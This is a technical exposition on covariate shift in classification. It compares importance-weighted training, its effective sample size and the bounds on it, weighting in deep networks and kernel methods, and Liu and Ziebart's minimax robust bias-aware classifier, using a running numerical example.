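The weights usually have to be estimated from unlabelled inputs. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) notes that this is as hard as estimating a probability density, which is hard in many dimensions. Kimura and Hino add that the estimates get much worse when source and target are far apart. They describe one remedy, which is to build a chain of intermediate datasets between the two and multiply the density ratios between successive datasets. The theory below assumes the weights are known.

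### Correct and incorrect models

A model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true P(y|x) at every x. Weighting then gains nothing in the limit of infinite training data. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) explains why. Let θ* be the true parameters and θ any others. At a given x, the expected log loss under θ exceeds that under θ* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, which is never negative. Since θ* is best at each x, it is best for every distribution of inputs, including the source and the target. Shimodaira showed that ordinary unweighted fitting is asymptotically optimal in this case.

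Weighting also makes the estimated slope less precise here. If the true log-odds in the running example are 1.5x everywhere, the unweighted slope has a standard error of about 0.10 with 1,000 training points. The usual formula for the standard error of the weighted slope gives infinity, because the weights vary too much.

If the model is misspecified, no setting of its parameters is right everywhere, and the weights on the training examples determine where it makes errors. Shimodaira found that the best weight in the limit of unlimited data is the ratio of target to source density.

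One rule from the first section has log-odds of 1.5x for x between −3 and 3 and zero elsewhere, so both labels are equally likely outside that range. No logistic regression can represent this rule. With unlimited data, the slope that minimises log loss is 1.45 under the source distribution and 0.53 under the target distribution.

| | True rule | Unweighted fit | Weighted fit | Uniform prediction |
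|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of class 1 at x = 1 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| at x = 4 | 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| at x = 8 | 0.5 | 0.99999 | 0.986 | 0.5 |
| Average log loss on the target (bits) | 0.65 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 1 |

The unweighted classifier does worse on the target distribution than a classifier that ignores its input. Weighting fixes this, but it does so by flattening the fitted line everywhere. At x = 1, where data is plentiful and the unweighted fit was nearly right, the weighted fit is underconfident. At x = 4, where the label is a coin toss, it still gives one outcome a probability of 89%, and by x = 12 that probability reaches 99.8%.

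A weighted logistic regression is still a logistic regression, so unless its slope is zero, its predictions approach certainty rather than becoming uniform as inputs move away from the training data. Weighting changes how fast this happens, as a weight penalty does. Liu and Ziebart treat importance weighting as a special case of their minimax approach, which can also produce classifiers whose predictions become uniform away from the data.

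### A few examples carry the loss

The fit in the table assumed unlimited data. With a finite training set, a few examples can carry most of the weight, and the effective sample size measures how bad this is. Suppose n independent values each have variance s². Their weighted average has variance s² · Σw_i² / (Σw_i)². A plain average of m values has variance s²/m, so the weighted average is as precise as a plain average of

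n_eff = (Σw_i)² / Σw_i²

values. If all the weights are equal, n_eff is n. If one weight dwarfs the others, n_eff is close to 1.

For large n, n_eff is about n / E_src[w²], because the average weight is 1. The second moment E_src[w²] therefore determines the price of weighting. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved a guarantee that depends on it. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in the model class satisfies

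R(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2^(5/4) · √(E_src[w²]) · [(p · log(2en/p) + log(4/δ)) / n]^(3/8).

R(h) is the target loss, R̂_w(h) is the weighted training loss, and p measures the flexibility of the model class. The weights may be unbounded as long as their second moment is finite. The exponent 3/8 is slightly worse than the 1/2 that bounded weights allow. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the last term takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of 4 times.

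Unbounded weights are common and often harmless. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* gives the example of two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 0.05. The weight grows without limit as x increases, but it is large only where both densities are very small. The second moment of the weights is 1.0025, so weighting reduces the effective sample size by only about 0.25%.

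A difference in spread is more dangerous. For normal distributions, Cortes and colleagues showed that the second moment of the weights is finite only if the target variance is less than twice the source variance. With source variance 1, equal means and target variance v, the second moment is 1 / √(v(2 − v)).

| Target variance | Second moment of the weights | Effective sample size from 1,000 points |
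|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 1.15 | 866 |
| 1.9 | 2.29 | 436 |
| 1.99 | 7.09 | 141 |
| 2 or more | infinite | a vanishing share of n as n grows |

The target variance in the running example is 4, so the condition fails. The second moment is the integral of w(x)² · P_src(x). Here the integrand is about 0.1 · e^(x²/4), which grows as x moves away from zero, so the integral is infinite. Multiplying by the small losses of a confident and correct classifier far from zero does not make it finite, because those losses shrink only like e^(−1.5|x|).

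About 6 in every 100 training sets of 1,000 points contain an input more than 4 from zero. That input has a weight of at least 202, about as much as 400 points at zero, and carries roughly a sixth or more of the total weight, so its label alone can move the whole line. The other 94 training sets contain no such input, so their weighted loss leaves out a region with 4.6% of the target's inputs. This skew fits Kouw and Loog's finding, reported by Kimura and Hino, that weighted estimates of target error were consistently too low.

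Weighting can still converge when the condition is violated. The average weight here is finite, so the law of large numbers applies, but convergence is slow. By the reasoning that Cortes and colleagues use for a similar example, the most extreme of n source inputs has a weight of order n^0.75. Its square, n^1.5, is of the same order as the sum of squared weights, so the effective sample size grows roughly like the square root of n. A hundred times more data gives about ten times the effective sample. In their example, the target standard deviation is 10 times the source's, the largest weight is of order n^0.99, and a handful of points determine which classifier is chosen.

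They also ran a simulation in two dimensions. The source and the target were each a mixture of two normal distributions, and the two mixtures shared one centre. Labels were positive inside a circle around that centre. Weighted training learned quickly when the source standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, but when it was 0.3 times the target's, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points.

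### Smaller weights

Dividing the weights by their total is common, but it does not help with this problem. It multiplies the training loss by a constant, so the same classifier minimises it. The exception is when there is also a penalty on the parameters, because the penalty's relative strength would change. Reducing the variance requires shrinking the largest weights relative to the rest, which biases the loss.

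One method raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 0 gives unweighted training and 1 gives fully weighted training. For samples of moderate size, Shimodaira recommended an intermediate λ, chosen by a criterion that estimates the expected loss. In the running example, the second moment is finite when λ is below 2/3. At λ = 0.5, the weight at x = 4 falls from 202 to 14, and the effective sample size is 80% of n.

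The bias here amounts to fitting the classifier as though the target had variance 1.6 instead of 4, because the source density times √w(x) is proportional to a normal density with variance 1.6. Most of the sparse region the classifier was meant to handle therefore contributes little to the objective.

Another method, relative weighting, divides the target density by a mixture of the two densities:

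P_trg(x) / ((1 − λ) · P_src(x) + λ · P_trg(x)).

This weight never exceeds 1/λ. With λ = 0.5, the weight at x = 4 is 1.99. Training then treats inputs near 4 as about twice as common as they are in the source, although they are about 200 times as common in the target. Kimura and Hino describe both methods as trading an unbiased loss for stability.

Whether that trade-off helps depends on the problem. In the simulation with a ratio of 0.75, Cortes and colleagues capped the largest weights at a threshold. This made no difference until the cap reached the largest 1% of weights, and then it made performance worse. They expect capping to help less when the large weights are real than when they come from estimation error. As an alternative, they grouped the examples by weight and gave each example its group's average weight. When they chose the number of groups by cross-validation, the classifier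 learned faster than with the full weights.

### Why the weights fade in neural networks

A network that can classify every training example correctly doesn't have to accept errors in one place to avoid them in another, so it is unclear what effect the weights should have. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested their effect on CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, using 5,000 training images of each. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 passes through the data.

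Early in training, a heavier weight on dogs made the network call more images dogs. The effect then faded, and by the end the weighting had no clear relation to the share of images it called dogs. This was true of the cat and dog test images, of images from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, and of random noise. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the label, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same weighting but different random starts. (Each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine networks, which favors the first figure.) For images from the other eight classes, the figures were 74% and 71%.

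The four separable training points from the previous section (−2 and −1 in class 0, 1 and 2 in class 1) show the mechanism. Give class 1 a weight of 256. Once the slope b is large, nearly all the remaining loss comes from the points at −1 and 1, and it is about

256 · e^(−(b + a)) + e^(−(b − a)),

where a is the intercept. The best intercept is half the logarithm of 256, or 2.77, whatever the slope. The boundary between the classes lies at −a/b, which is −0.28 when b is 10 and −0.028 when b is 100. So the weights add a constant to the log-odds, and gradient descent keeps raising the slope until the constant no longer matters.

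Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved this for linear classifiers in general. On separable data, gradient descent converges to the direction of the maximum-margin boundary, the one whose nearest training points are as far away as possible, and it does so with or without weights. After t steps, the remaining difference is at most of order

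(log n + D + M) / (γ · log t),

where γ is the largest achievable margin, M bounds the weights, and D measures how far the weights are from concentrating on the points nearest the boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they change the speed but not the destination. The speed is low in any case, since halving the bound takes t² steps in place of t. Where the classes overlap, Xu and colleagues found that the weights do determine the solution, which is why they had a lasting effect on the logistic regression in the earlier table.

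Several common training choices bring back some of the effect of weighting. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on the network's squared parameters did so, presumably by stopping them from growing, while dropout, which doesn't limit their growth, did not. Batch normalisation also preserved an effect in a residual network, for reasons they could not identify. Stopping early keeps some of the effect too. A language model that practitioners usually finetune for three or four passes needed more than 100 before the effect of extreme weights settled down. How much the weights count therefore depends on the penalty or the stopping time, and the density ratio doesn't determine either.

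Flipping 5% of the training labels made the true classes overlap, but this made little difference because the network could still fit every training label. Removing examples of one class, however, had a clear effect on predictions, and weighting the loss did not undo it.

These experiments weighted examples by class, which corrects for label shift. Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. The argument about separable data applies equally to weights that depend on the input. Vo and Truong (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, also apply the same experimental framework to covariate shift.

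### A loss with a heavier tail

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that the loss function, not the size of the network, makes importance weighting ineffective. Under log loss, the loss on a correctly classified point falls exponentially as its margin (the score in favour of the correct class) grows. Giving a point a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies do not move the maximum-margin boundary.

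Their replacement falls more slowly. For a margin z above some threshold β, it is

1 / (z − β + 1)^α,

with an ordinary loss such as a rescaled log loss below the threshold. Under an exponential tail, a point with weight 256 has the same loss as an unweighted point when its margin is larger by log 256, or 5.5, which becomes trivial as margins grow. With the polynomial tail and α = 1, its margin has to be about 256 times as large, and that ratio does not fade. On separable data, gradient descent converges to the direction that minimises the sum of w_i / m_i^α, where m_i is the margin of point i for a parameter vector of length 1. For the four points above, with α = 1, the boundary settles at about −0.67 and stays there.

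Once a model fits all its training data, the weights that make the training loss an unbiased estimate of the target loss are not necessarily the best ones. Wang and colleagues studied two clusters in a space with many more dimensions than examples, with τ times as many training examples in one class as in the other and a balanced test set. Weighting by the density ratio would give the rare class a weight of τ. Their guarantee instead uses a weight close to τ³, because with α = 1 this keeps the two classes' effects on the parameters balanced during training. With this weighting, the error goes to zero as the dimension and the sample grow, provided that the clusters move apart fast enough. The maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe.

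They tested the new loss on two image tasks, training each network until it classified every training image correctly. The first task was to tell cats from dogs, with a 10:1 imbalance between the classes. The second was to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Hair colour and sex together divided the training images into groups of 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33, while the test set had 180 images from each group. Weighting improved accuracy on both tasks with the new loss but had little effect with log loss. Raising the weights to a power above 1 helped further, and the new loss beat weighted log loss by up to 9 percentage points. Early stopping helped both losses and narrowed the gap between them on the celebrity photographs. After extensive tuning, a competing method that rescales the scores for each class did 2 points better on the cats and dogs.

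The celebrity task is close to covariate shift, because the photograph shows the hair colour and only the mix of photographs changes. But even the rarest group had 33 training examples, so the results measure accuracy within groups the network was trained on and don't show what it does with a kind of image it has never seen. A linear classifier trained with the polynomial loss still has a score that grows in proportion to distance from the decision boundary. The score is no longer a log-odds, because at the best fit the odds grow roughly with the square of a large score rather than exponentially. The classifier therefore still approaches certainty far from the boundary, but more slowly.

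### Kernel methods

Kernel ridge regression has an exact formula that shows what weighting does in a flexible model. It predicts a number from the similarity K(x, x_i) between the new input and each training input, and it minimises

(1/n) Σ w(x_i) · (f(x_i) − y_i)² + λ‖f‖²,

where ‖f‖ measures how complicated the function f is. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *High-Dimensional Kernel Methods under Covariate Shift*, write the solution as

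f(x) = K(x, X) · (K(X, X) + λn · W⁻¹)⁻¹ · y.

K(x, X) contains the similarities between x and the training inputs, K(X, X) contains the similarities among the training inputs, and W has the weights on its diagonal. The weights appear only in the term λn · W⁻¹, so training points with larger weights are smoothed less. With one training point, K = 1 and λ = 1, the prediction at that point is 50% of its label if the weight is 1, 91% if the weight is 10, and 9% if the weight is 0.1. If λ is zero, the prediction equals the label and the weights have no effect, much as in an unpenalised network.

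Chen and colleagues found that reweighting can reduce the variance of the predictions in high dimensions. When λ is close to zero, their bound on the bias includes a constant that depends only on the shift, but with a suitable λ the bias can go to zero. According to *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Covariate and Target Shifts* (2022), Ma and colleagues showed that in lower dimensions, truncated weights give the best possible learning rate up to a logarithmic factor if the second moment is finite. The running example fails this condition.

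The formula also separates the effect of the weights from the behaviour far from the data, because the new input x enters only through K(x, X). With a Gaussian kernel and any positive weights, the prediction goes to zero far from the training inputs, like the scores of an RBF network. With a polynomial kernel, the similarities can grow without limit, and the prediction generally grows with them.

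## The minimax argument for uniform predictions

Importance weighting does not stop logistic regression from extrapolating. Liu and Ziebart instead choose the predictions that have the smallest loss under the worst labels the training data allow. The predictions of the resulting robust bias-aware classifier become uniform where training data are scarce.

A minimax prediction minimises the largest loss that could occur. Suppose we know nothing about which of two classes an input belongs to, and we give class 1 a probability of p. In the worst case the true class is the one we thought less probable, so the loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the smaller of p and 1 − p. This loss is 3.3 bits at p = 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 1 bit only at p = 0.5, so the minimax prediction is uniform. Training data complicate this argument because they rule out some labelling rules but not others.

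### A game between predictor and adversary

Liu and Ziebart set the problem up as a game with two players. The predictor chooses the probabilities P̂(y|x) for every input. The adversary then chooses the true probabilities, written P̌(y|x), to make the average log loss on the target as large as possible. The predictor knows this and solves

min over P̂, max over P̌, of E_trg[−Σ_y P̌(y|x) · log P̂(y|x)].

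The labelled data limit the adversary's choice. Liu and Ziebart pick some functions f(x, y) of the input and label, and measure the average of each over the source data. These averages are the statistics, and the adversary may only use labelling rules that reproduce them:

E_src[Σ_y P̌(y|x) · f(x, y)] = c,

where c is the measured average.

In the running example, let f be xy, the input multiplied by its label of 0 or 1. If the labels follow log-odds of 1.5x, c is 0.265. (Liu and Ziebart also match the average of y, which changes nothing here because the example is symmetric.) The adversary can choose any rule that gives an average of 0.265, including rules that follow 1.5x near zero but not farther out. The loss is averaged over target inputs, but the constraint is averaged over source inputs. Far from zero, where the target has many inputs and the source has few, the adversary can therefore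 raise the loss a lot while barely changing the source average.

### Why the solution maximises entropy

The entropy of a distribution is the expected log loss from using that distribution to predict outcomes drawn from it. No other prediction has a lower expected loss. Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. If the adversary had to move first, the predictor would copy the adversary's rule, so the adversary would choose the allowed rule with the highest entropy.

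Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, show that under very general conditions the order of play makes no difference. They credit the result for log loss to Topsøe (1979). The proof is short when the constraints fix the averages of some statistics. The distribution with the highest entropy then has an exponential form, so its logarithm is a constant plus a weighted sum of those statistics. Its expected log loss therefore depends on the true distribution only through the averages, which the constraints fix. The loss is thus the same for every allowed distribution and equals the entropy of the maximum-entropy distribution. Any other prediction would have a higher loss if the maximum-entropy distribution were the true one, so its worst-case loss would be higher.

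Liu and Ziebart apply this to predictions that depend on an input. Their robust classifier maximises the average entropy of its predictions over target inputs, subject to matching the statistics over source inputs.

### The solution and how to fit it

For two classes and the single statistic xy, the solution takes one step of calculus. Let p(x) be the probability of class 1 and H(p) the entropy in natural-log units. With a multiplier θ for the constraint, the quantity to maximise is

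∫ P_trg(x) · H(p(x)) dx + θ · [∫ P_src(x) · x · p(x) dx − c].

The derivative of H with respect to p is minus the log-odds. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero at each x gives

−P_trg(x) · log-odds(x) + θ · P_src(x) · x = 0, or log-odds(x) = r(x) · θx.

The log-odds are the linear function from logistic regression multiplied by the density ratio r(x). With more classes and statistics, P̂(y|x) is proportional to exp(r(x) · θ·f(x, y)).

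If the source and target distributions are the same, r(x) is 1 everywhere and the solution is ordinary logistic regression. Logistic regression is therefore also a minimax classifier, but only for new inputs from the source distribution. Where the source density is zero, r(x) is zero and the prediction is uniform, so the method does not need the source's support to cover the target's. As the target density approaches zero, r(x) grows without limit and the prediction becomes certain. This certainty adds almost nothing to the expected loss in the game, because almost no target inputs fall there, but it could lead to large losses if someone misjudged where target inputs fall.

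Fitting θ appears to require labels from the target, because θ should minimise the target loss. In natural-log units that loss is

E_trg[log(1 + e^(r(x)θx))] − θ · E_trg[r(x) · x · y].

The labels appear only in the last term. Multiplying the target density by r(x) gives the source density, so E_trg[r(x) · x · y] equals E_src[xy], the statistic c. The derivative of the target log-likelihood with respect to θ is

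c − E_src[x · P̂(1|x)],

which is the measured statistic minus the value that the predictions imply. Gradient ascent raises θ while the predictions fall short of c and lowers it when they overshoot. On a training set this gradient is the average of x_i · (y_i − P̂(1|x_i)), in which no example has an importance weight.

### The running example

Here r(x) is 2e^(−3x²/8), and matching the statistic of 0.265 gives θ = 1.56.

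| x | Density ratio r(x) | Logistic regression | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.068 | 0.989 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.9975 | 0.51 |

The robust classifier's probability for class 1 peaks at 0.90 near x = 1.15 and then falls back towards one half. Although it is designed to be cautious, it is more confident than logistic regression at x = 1. This is because both classifiers must produce the same average of xy over the source. Inputs more than 1.4 from zero contribute half of that average for logistic regression but only about 35% for the robust classifier, which is less confident there and so has to be more confident closer to zero. Liu and Ziebart describe this as pushing certainty to places where the target density is low.

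The next table gives the average log loss on the target, in bits, under three possible rules. All three have log-odds of 1.5x for x between -3 and 3. Each classifier is fitted to unlimited source data that follow the rule in its row.

| True rule beyond 3 | Logistic regression | Importance-weighted | Robust | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The line continues | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Labels are coin tosses | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1 |
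| The line reverses sign | 1.57 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 1 |

The robust classifier's loss hardly changes because the statistic hardly changes. Reversing every label probability beyond 3 lowers the average of xy from 0.265 to 0.256. With 1,000 training points, the standard error of that average is 0.021, so this statistic could not reveal the reversal. Liu and Ziebart's central argument against extrapolation is that labels at the fringes of the source could take either value with almost no effect on the measured statistic.

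### When the game produces importance weighting

Liu and Ziebart also prove that importance-weighted logistic regression solves the same kind of game with a different constraint. In this version, the adversary must match the weighted average E_src[w(x) · x · y] over target inputs instead of source inputs. The target density then appears in both the loss and the constraint, so it cancels in the derivation above. The log-odds become θx, where θ minimises the importance-weighted loss.

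The two methods therefore differ in what they assume the source data measure. Liu and Ziebart call it a very strong assumption that reweighted source statistics generalise fully to the target, which is fair for a small sample. But under covariate shift, with known weights and a source whose support covers the target's, E_src[w(x) · x · y] equals the target average of xy by the identity that justifies importance weighting. With unlimited data the stronger constraint is therefore true, and a classifier that leaves it out ignores available information. In the first row of the table, leaving it out raises the loss from 0.52 to 0.74 bits. With 1,000 points, however, the weighted average is unreliable in the running example because the weights have an infinite second moment.

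### The 2014 experiment

Liu and Ziebart compared the robust classifier with logistic regression and importance-weighted logistic regression on four public datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository.

| Dataset | Features | Examples | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 22 | 8,124 | edible or poisonous |
| Car | 6 | 1,728 | not acceptable, or any other rating |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 958 | whether X wins |
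| Nursery | 8 | 12,960 | not recommended, or any other rating |

The experiments used 50 biased source samples and 50 unbiased target samples for each dataset. Source examples were picked in proportion to randomly drawn sampling probabilities, so that they came from concentrated parts of the input space. The statistics were averages of the label times each feature and the label times each feature squared.

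The robust classifier had an average loss below 1 bit on all four datasets, which was a statistically significant improvement on uniform predictions. Both versions of logistic regression had losses significantly above 1 bit on Mushroom, Car and Tic-tac-toe, but did better than the robust classifier on Nursery. Liu and Ziebart explain that the pattern learned from the source tended to hold in the target on Nursery, and they cite the no-free-lunch theorem to explain why no method is always best. Even within Car, importance weighting beat the robust classifier on some of the 50 samples and did much worse on many others.

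A heavy enough penalty on the parameters drives the log-odds of any of these classifiers to zero, which guarantees a loss of 1 bit. Logistic regression therefore need not do worse than uniform predictions. Liu and Ziebart used a heavy penalty for the two logistic methods and only a mild one for their own, and they point out that nobody can choose the best penalty by cross-validation without target labels. Their experiment shows that a user who can't check the results may easily choose too small a penalty, and that the robust classifier depends less on that choice. They also introduced the bias artificially and limited how extreme the estimated density ratios could be.

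This work justifies uniform predictions in sparse regions only if we accept four premises: the chosen statistics are all we know about the labels, the worst case is the right standard, log loss is the right loss, and we know both input densities.

### How much the training data tell us

In the running example, a single average leaves out much of the information in the training data. Of 1,000 training points, about 240 lie at a distance between 0.75 and 1.25 from zero. About 81% of them have the label that is more common on their side, but the robust classifier predicts about 89% for that label. This difference is about three standard errors, so the classifier is inconsistent with the data in a region where data are plentiful.

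The adversary has less freedom when it must match more statistics of the source data. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, illustrate this with two input features and partly overlapping source and target distributions. With averages of the features alone, the target log loss was 0.74 and the classifier's own entropy was 0.93. Adding second- and third-order statistics, such as squares and cubes of the features, lowered the loss to 0.53 and the entropy to 0.73. The classifier needed the extra statistics to stop the adversary from choosing rules that the source data contradict, not to draw a curve, since the true boundary between the classes was a straight line.

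Liu and colleagues use a kernel, which here acts like a very large set of statistics. They prove that the target loss converges to the lowest possible loss if the kernel is universal, meaning that it can approximate any continuous function, and if the penalty shrinks slowly enough as data accumulate. The theorem requires exact density ratios, and the result for error rates also requires both densities to be positive everywhere.

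The running example meets the condition on the densities, so with enough data and a universal kernel, the predictions at x = 4 would eventually move from uniform to the true probabilities. The caution in sparse regions therefore comes from finite data and a limited set of statistics. Someone must choose those statistics and how closely the adversary has to match them, so the minimax method has an inductive bias like any other classifier. The features determine how logistic regression extends the pattern beyond the data, and how far beyond the data the robust classifier makes confident predictions.

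Liu and colleagues tested the kernel version on samples of 200 source and 200 target points, or 2,000 of each for MNIST digits. For the Abalone data, they trained on infant sea snails and tested on adults. The table gives the average log loss on the target points, in bits.

| Dataset | Uniform | Kernel robust | Robust | Logistic regression | Importance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle (4 classes) | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.94 | 8.15 | 4.94 |
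| Segment (7 classes) | 2.81 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 4.37 | 4.01 |
| Abalone (3 classes) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 8.73 | 2.09 |
| MNIST, 7 or 9, noisy test images | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| MNIST, 3 or 8, noisy test images | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

The robust methods avoid the very large losses of the two logistic methods. But on Vehicle and Abalone they are almost no better than uniform predictions, so their probabilities give the user very little information. Most of their advantage there comes from avoiding confident errors. On the digits, where the shift came from added noise, the kernel version is clearly useful.

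### Whether to prepare for the worst case

Minimax reasoning ignores how plausible each labelling rule is. In the loss table for the running example, the robust classifier's loss is 0.22 bits higher than logistic regression's if the line continues and 0.31 bits lower if the labels become coin tosses. Someone who considers only these two possibilities should prefer logistic regression if the line has more than about a 59% chance of continuing. If the alternative is instead importance weighting with unlimited data, the break-even chance is only about a third. A person with definite beliefs of this kind could do better than either choice by averaging the predictions of the two labelling rules.

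Grünwald and Dawid say that they neither advocate nor criticise the maximum entropy principle, and that minimax methods have problems. For example, they note that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Their generalisation of the principle to other losses has the same problem.

The case for uniform predictions does not depend on the assumption that the labels are random. It may appear to, because the adversary's best choice in a sparse region is a coin toss, which no classifier could predict, so preparing for it seems odd. But Grünwald and Dawid also study a game that scores a prediction by its excess loss over the best possible prediction, so a coin toss does the predictor no harm. With two classes and no statistic restricting the labels, the minimax prediction in that game is still uniform, because the adversary now picks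 a definite label and any prediction that leans one way can lean the wrong way.

The minimax argument assumes that errors in either direction are equally plausible. A radiologist who has seen the adult X-rays might expect most three-year-olds to have normal hearts, but the basic robust classifier can't use that expectation. If 10% of adult hearts are enlarged, the classifier matches that rate over the adult images but predicts a 50% chance of an enlarged heart for a child whose image is far from all of them.

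### Other losses

Uniform predictions are minimax for log loss because log loss is symmetric in the labels. Suppose instead that missing an enlarged heart has a loss of 9 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, and that we know nothing about a particular child. If we say "enlarged" with probability q, the expected loss is 9(1 − q) when the heart is enlarged and q when it is normal. These are equal at q = 0.9, and any other q makes one of them larger, so the minimax decision is to say "enlarged" 90% of the time. Grünwald and Dawid's general theory covers such cases by defining the entropy for each loss as the smallest expected loss that someone who knew the distribution could achieve.

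If the goal is to be right as often as possible, the robust classifier's lower confidence in sparse regions may make no difference. The density ratio is positive, so multiplying the log-odds by it never changes their sign, and the classifier still extrapolates its labels into those regions. At x = 4, for example, the probability of class 1 is 0.51, so a user who has to name a label will still name class 1.

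Liu and colleagues' measurements fit this. Without kernels, the robust classifier and logistic regression were about equally accurate on Vehicle (both 36%), Segment (67% and 68%) and Abalone (48% and 47%), although their log losses were far apart. *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (Mai, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports mixed results on three other datasets. The robust classifier was more accurate than plain logistic regression on census records (70% and 62%), but less accurate on credit risks (67% and 69%) and drug use (66% and 67%). In that study, the chance that an example has a label depends on the label itself, even given the features. This violates covariate shift, so the comparison does not test the robust classifier under its own assumptions.

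Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, replaced log loss with the error rate. On two-dimensional data, the resulting classifier was more certain than the log-loss version where source and target overlapped, and similarly uncertain where source data were missing. On four UCI datasets, it was 1 to 8 percentage points more accurate than an importance-weighted support vector machine, a common classifier that separates classes by a wide margin. The difference was not statistically significant on one of the four.

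### Where the density ratio comes from

The robust classifier needs r(x) at every input, and in practice r(x) has to be estimated. Both 2017 papers use a logistic regression trained to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the two samples are the same size, the estimate of r(x) is the predicted probability that x came from the source divided by the predicted probability that it came from the target.

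This procedure can fail in the running example. Source and target both have mean zero, so a logistic regression with x as its only feature cannot distinguish them. It returns r(x) = 1 everywhere, which reduces the robust classifier to ordinary logistic regression. Adding x² as a feature solves the problem because the logarithm of the true ratio is quadratic in x. In their 2017 experiments, Liu and Ziebart used only first-order features for this step and considered them sufficient in most cases.

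The estimate is itself an extrapolation, because it rests on few source points in the regions where the rarity of source data matters most to the classifier. Liu (2016), in *Robust Classification under Covariate Shift with Application to Active Learning*, listed the requirements for the density ratio among the open questions, and Liu and colleagues left the analysis of inaccurate ratios to future work. The guarantee against doing worse than uniform holds only if the statistics and densities are accurate, and one result suggests that inaccuracy is a real problem. On a spam dataset in the 2017 study of feature views, the basic robust classifier had an average log loss of 1.80, whereas a uniform prediction over the two classes would have had a log loss of no more than 1.

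Even with an exact density ratio, the robust classifier's prediction for a given input depends on the target distribution. In the running example, it gives class 1 a probability of 0.80 at x = 2, but it would give 0.95 if the target were the same as the source. Two hospitals with identical training data could therefore give the same patient different probabilities because their other patients differ. This makes sense for a method that minimises average loss over all of a hospital's patients, but less sense if the user reads the number as the probability that this patient is ill.

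### Too cautious with many features

The density ratio becomes more extreme as the number of features grows. Suppose an input has several independent features, each with the source and target distributions of the running example. The features' density ratios multiply, so for a typical target input (taking the geometric mean), the combined ratio is 0.45 with one feature, 0.018 with five and 0.0003 with ten. With ten features, almost every target prediction is uniform, even if the label depends on only one of them.

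In their 2017 study of feature views, Liu and Ziebart present this as the main weakness of the original method. In their largest experiment, they classified documents into six categories using two languages at a time. For example, they might train on the English and French versions and test on the German and French versions, so that one language stayed the same. A uniform prediction over the six categories has a log loss of 2.58 bits.

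| Languages in training → testing | Robust with views | Robust | Logistic regression | Importance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, French → German, French | 1.88 | 2.44 | 11.04 | 10.39 |
| English, German → French, German | 1.69 | 2.38 | 6.53 | 6.15 |
| Italian, German → French, German | 1.96 | 2.48 | 8.40 | 7.59 |
| English, Italian → German, Italian | 1.94 | 2.54 | 12.72 | 8.31 |

The basic robust classifier improved on uniform predictions by only 0.04 to 0.2 bits. The version with views did much better because it treats groups of features separately. A view is a group of features, x_v, such as the French version of a document. If the designer assumes that the source data show how this view relates to the labels, whatever the other features are, the view's part of the log-odds is scaled by

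P_src(x_v) / P_trg(x_v)

in place of the ratio for all features together. The French words had similar distributions in training and testing, so this ratio stayed moderate and the classifier could use them with some confidence. In the example with ten independent features, treating the one relevant feature as its own view would restore the density ratio of the one-dimensional case.

### Assumptions about what carries over

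Views are a special case of a more general device for adding prior knowledge. The designer names a generalisation distribution P_gen(x), over which the source statistics are assumed to hold after reweighting. The log-odds for the running example then become

[P_gen(x) / P_trg(x)] · θx.

Choosing the source distribution for P_gen gives the robust classifier, and choosing the target distribution gives importance weighting. A normal distribution with standard deviation 1.5 lies between the source and target distributions. If the labels follow 1.5x throughout the region the weighted data cover, θ is about 1.61.

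| x | Robust (P_gen = source) | P_gen with standard deviation 1.5 | Importance-weighted (P_gen = target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.989 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.9975 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.9999 |

The wider distribution keeps predictions from returning to one half until about x = 6. It also reintroduces importance weights, P_gen(x) / P_src(x), into the estimate of the statistic. Its variance of 2.25 is more than twice the source's, which is already enough to give these weights an infinite second moment.

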